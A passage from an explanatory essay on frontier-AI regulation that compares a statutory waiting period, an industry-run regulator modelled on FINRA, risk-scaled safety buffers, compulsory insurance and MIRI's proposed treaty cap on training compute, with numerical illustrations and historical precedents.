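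On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law of his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the law would let the government block models it judged unsafe and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.

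The waiting period is the part closest to a bright-line rule, because an inspector with access to a company's records could count the days. If a company needs 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last one, it can build about three a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to two, and a 90-day wait to about 1.7. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would reduce it only to 2.7. The actual reductions would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. It might also dispute when the wait began if it was still adjusting the new model.

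Since 1976, American law has required companies planning a large merger to notify the government and then usually wait 30 days before they combine. This rule is easy to enforce because mergers are hard to hide. A company could hide its internal use of a new model much more easily, so this proposal depends on the evaluators.

Prospects for a law improved in the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may respond unfavorably. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei does, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, objects that regulation would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors.

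### A regulator run by the industry

Congress could instead let the industry write the rules, subject to a government agency's approval. American stockbrokers already work under this system. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that more than 3,000 brokerage firms must join. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine a firm or expel it from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves the rules and hears appeals. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is among those who have proposed a similar body for AI.

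Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes that Congress create a supervising agency and make every developer above a certain size join the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. Company staff would help write tests. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests. If those results were poor, the developer would have to reduce the danger or withhold the model. A developer that released the model anyway could have it suspended, be fined or, in an extreme case, be banned from operating.

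This design has several advantages over a voluntary agreement. A statute would protect the members from antitrust suits, and no large American developer could gain by refusing to join. The body could also pay market wages and update minor rules immediately, though the agency could reverse those updates. Competitors have worked under a system like this, FINRA, for decades. But FINRA mostly deals with frequent, limited harms that it can learn from, so its record doesn't show that such a system could prevent a catastrophe.

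One objection is that the members would shape the rules to suit themselves, as happened in finance. In 1994, economists reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, whom FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police, were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more a share when it could have been 12.5, which could cost an investor who bought and resold 1,000 shares an extra $125. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the governing board. The economists found the pattern in public price records, but outsiders have no comparable records of AI training.

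Thomas replies that companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see, and that compliance costs would hardly keep out new competitors when a frontier model costs billions. Even if Thomas is right about compliance costs, members could still favour incumbents by choosing tests that their own models do well on, or by setting a threshold just above what they plan to build. The balance of the board would also matter, because Thomas would give each company a seat. If there were a dozen members, it would take 13 independent directors to outvote them.

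Like the companies in Gan's model, members of such a body might still want stricter rules than any of them would follow alone. But they would base those rules on their own potential losses, and most of the victims of a catastrophe would be other people. Independent directors would have to represent those people.

Nuclear power offers a closer comparison than stockbroking because it has few operators and one accident can damage them all. After Three Mile Island, American operators created their own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. It has operated alongside the government's regulator for more than 45 years, but both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant for years.

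### Buffers that rise with risk

Another design comes from macro-prudential regulation, the branch of bank regulation that deals with threats to the whole financial system. A regulator would require developers to hold a safety buffer and to increase it as measured risk rose. The buffer might be money for compensating victims or computing power reserved for safety work.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and must reserve 5 percent of it for safety when risk is low, 10 percent when it is moderate and 20 percent when it is high. Moving from moderate to high would cost the developer another $1 billion a year. That is a lot of money, but a halt would cost much more, so the developer would have less reason to fight a finding of high risk. A regulator could also act on early and uncertain signs, which would be hard to justify if the only response were to stop the developer.

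The argument is untested in AI, and the banking precedent is mixed. After the 2007–09 crisis, international regulators created a capital buffer that national authorities could raise when lending grew too fast and lower in a downturn. The Bank of England used it, and cut the British buffer from 1 percent to zero when the pandemic began in March 2020. The Federal Reserve adopted its version in 2016 but kept it at zero through years of economic growth, which suggests that officials who have to decide when conditions are dangerous may never do so.

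A buffer would also need a measure of risk. If developers relied on their own tests, they would gain by reporting low risk, as German banks did with their loans. The regulator might also have to limit research, or developers could respond by racing harder there, as they do in Gan's model.

### Compulsory insurance

One proposal is to require developers to carry insurance in order to operate. This would put a price on danger without making lawmakers decide how much is acceptable, because an insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would inspect the company and charge more for weak safeguards.

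The price of insurance alone might have little effect. Suppose a policy covers $10 billion of damage and the chance of a claim that large is 1 percent a year. The expected loss is $100 million a year. Safeguards that halved the risk would save the company about $50 million a year in premiums, which is less than six hours of revenue at Anthropic's October rate. An insurer would have more influence if it could stop a release by refusing cover. But refusing would lose it a large customer, possibly to a more lenient insurer, just as New York drivers could go to another garage.

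Trout's study found that regulation by insurance has the most potential where an accident would mainly harm people other than a company's customers and where companies underestimate rare disasters. Frontier AI fits that description. Trout still concluded that insurers would need help from a carefully designed law. The law should focus on catastrophes, encourage a specialised insurer or one jointly owned by developers, and stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to object to another's carelessness.

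Parts of this have precedents. Nuclear operators must carry insurance, but Thomas reports that the private insurers' entire pool provides policies of only $500 million. Above that, American law makes the operators of all reactors share the cost of an accident, up to roughly $16 billion. A $500 million policy would cover 0.25% of a $200 billion loss, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

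For decades, cyber insurance did little to improve security, partly because insurers could not get reliable or current data. According to Thomas, insurers have recently had more success by insisting on basic precautions, such as installing software updates promptly. Insurers knew those precautions worked, but they know much less about what would stop an advanced model from causing a catastrophe. They could therefore enforce ordinary security at an AI company long before they could judge whether its models were safe.

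### A treaty cap on computation

None of these American designs would bind a developer in China. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, published a draft international agreement that the United States and China would lead. MIRI expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods.

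MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Europe's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10^23 FLOP. Members would monitor smaller runs, starting at 10^22. The ban would constrain developers immediately, since the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. People could go on using existing models, but no frontier developer could train a successor in the usual way.

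To verify the cap, members would have to know where the chips were. The draft would put any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. At the same assumed speed, 16 chips would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach 10^24, so a smaller hidden cluster would not be very useful on its own. Chips already in use would be harder to find than new ones. New chips are easier to track than most goods because one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, and only ASML makes the machines needed to produce them.

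A country that stayed outside the agreement could attract developers who wanted to escape the cap. MIRI proposes denying such countries advanced chips and letting members take escalating measures against anyone who continued towards superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are a successful precedent for restricting chips, but its members could replace the banned chemicals with substitutes, while more capable AI has none.

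Arms control provides both good and bad precedents for verification. Most countries that renounced nuclear weapons under the 1968 treaty have kept their word, with international inspectors checking their nuclear material. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined a ban on biological weapons that had no inspections, then secretly built a vast programme. Chips are more like nuclear material than like germs, because they are scarce, costly and hard to make. But running a computation leaves less physical evidence than enriching uranium.

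The two governments MIRI would put in charge are far from such an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither step limits what anyone may train. Amodei welcomed the channel but wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports, which gives China a reason to suspect that any joint limit would preserve an American lead. Trump's view of the contest leaves little room for a cap: "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said as he signed an accord with tech companies, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

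Critics can also argue that developers would evade a cap even if both countries signed. A developer might split a training run among many small sites or use smuggled chips. Better methods would also let developers do steadily more while staying under the cap, as they do with the thresholds in existing laws. MIRI therefore wants to ban research that makes training more efficient, with inspections and whistleblower protections. This ban would be much harder to enforce than the limit on chips, since a few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm. It would also outlaw some useful science.

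The objection about incumbents is stronger for a cap than for most other limits. If no one could train above 10^24 FLOP, a company that already owned a model trained with 10^26 could sell it for years without facing a comparable new rival. Governments could reduce this advantage by regulating prices or requiring the company to license its model. Incumbents would also lose a great deal, because investors have paid for future models as well as present ones. Amodei, whose company would be among those protected from new rivals, has called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".
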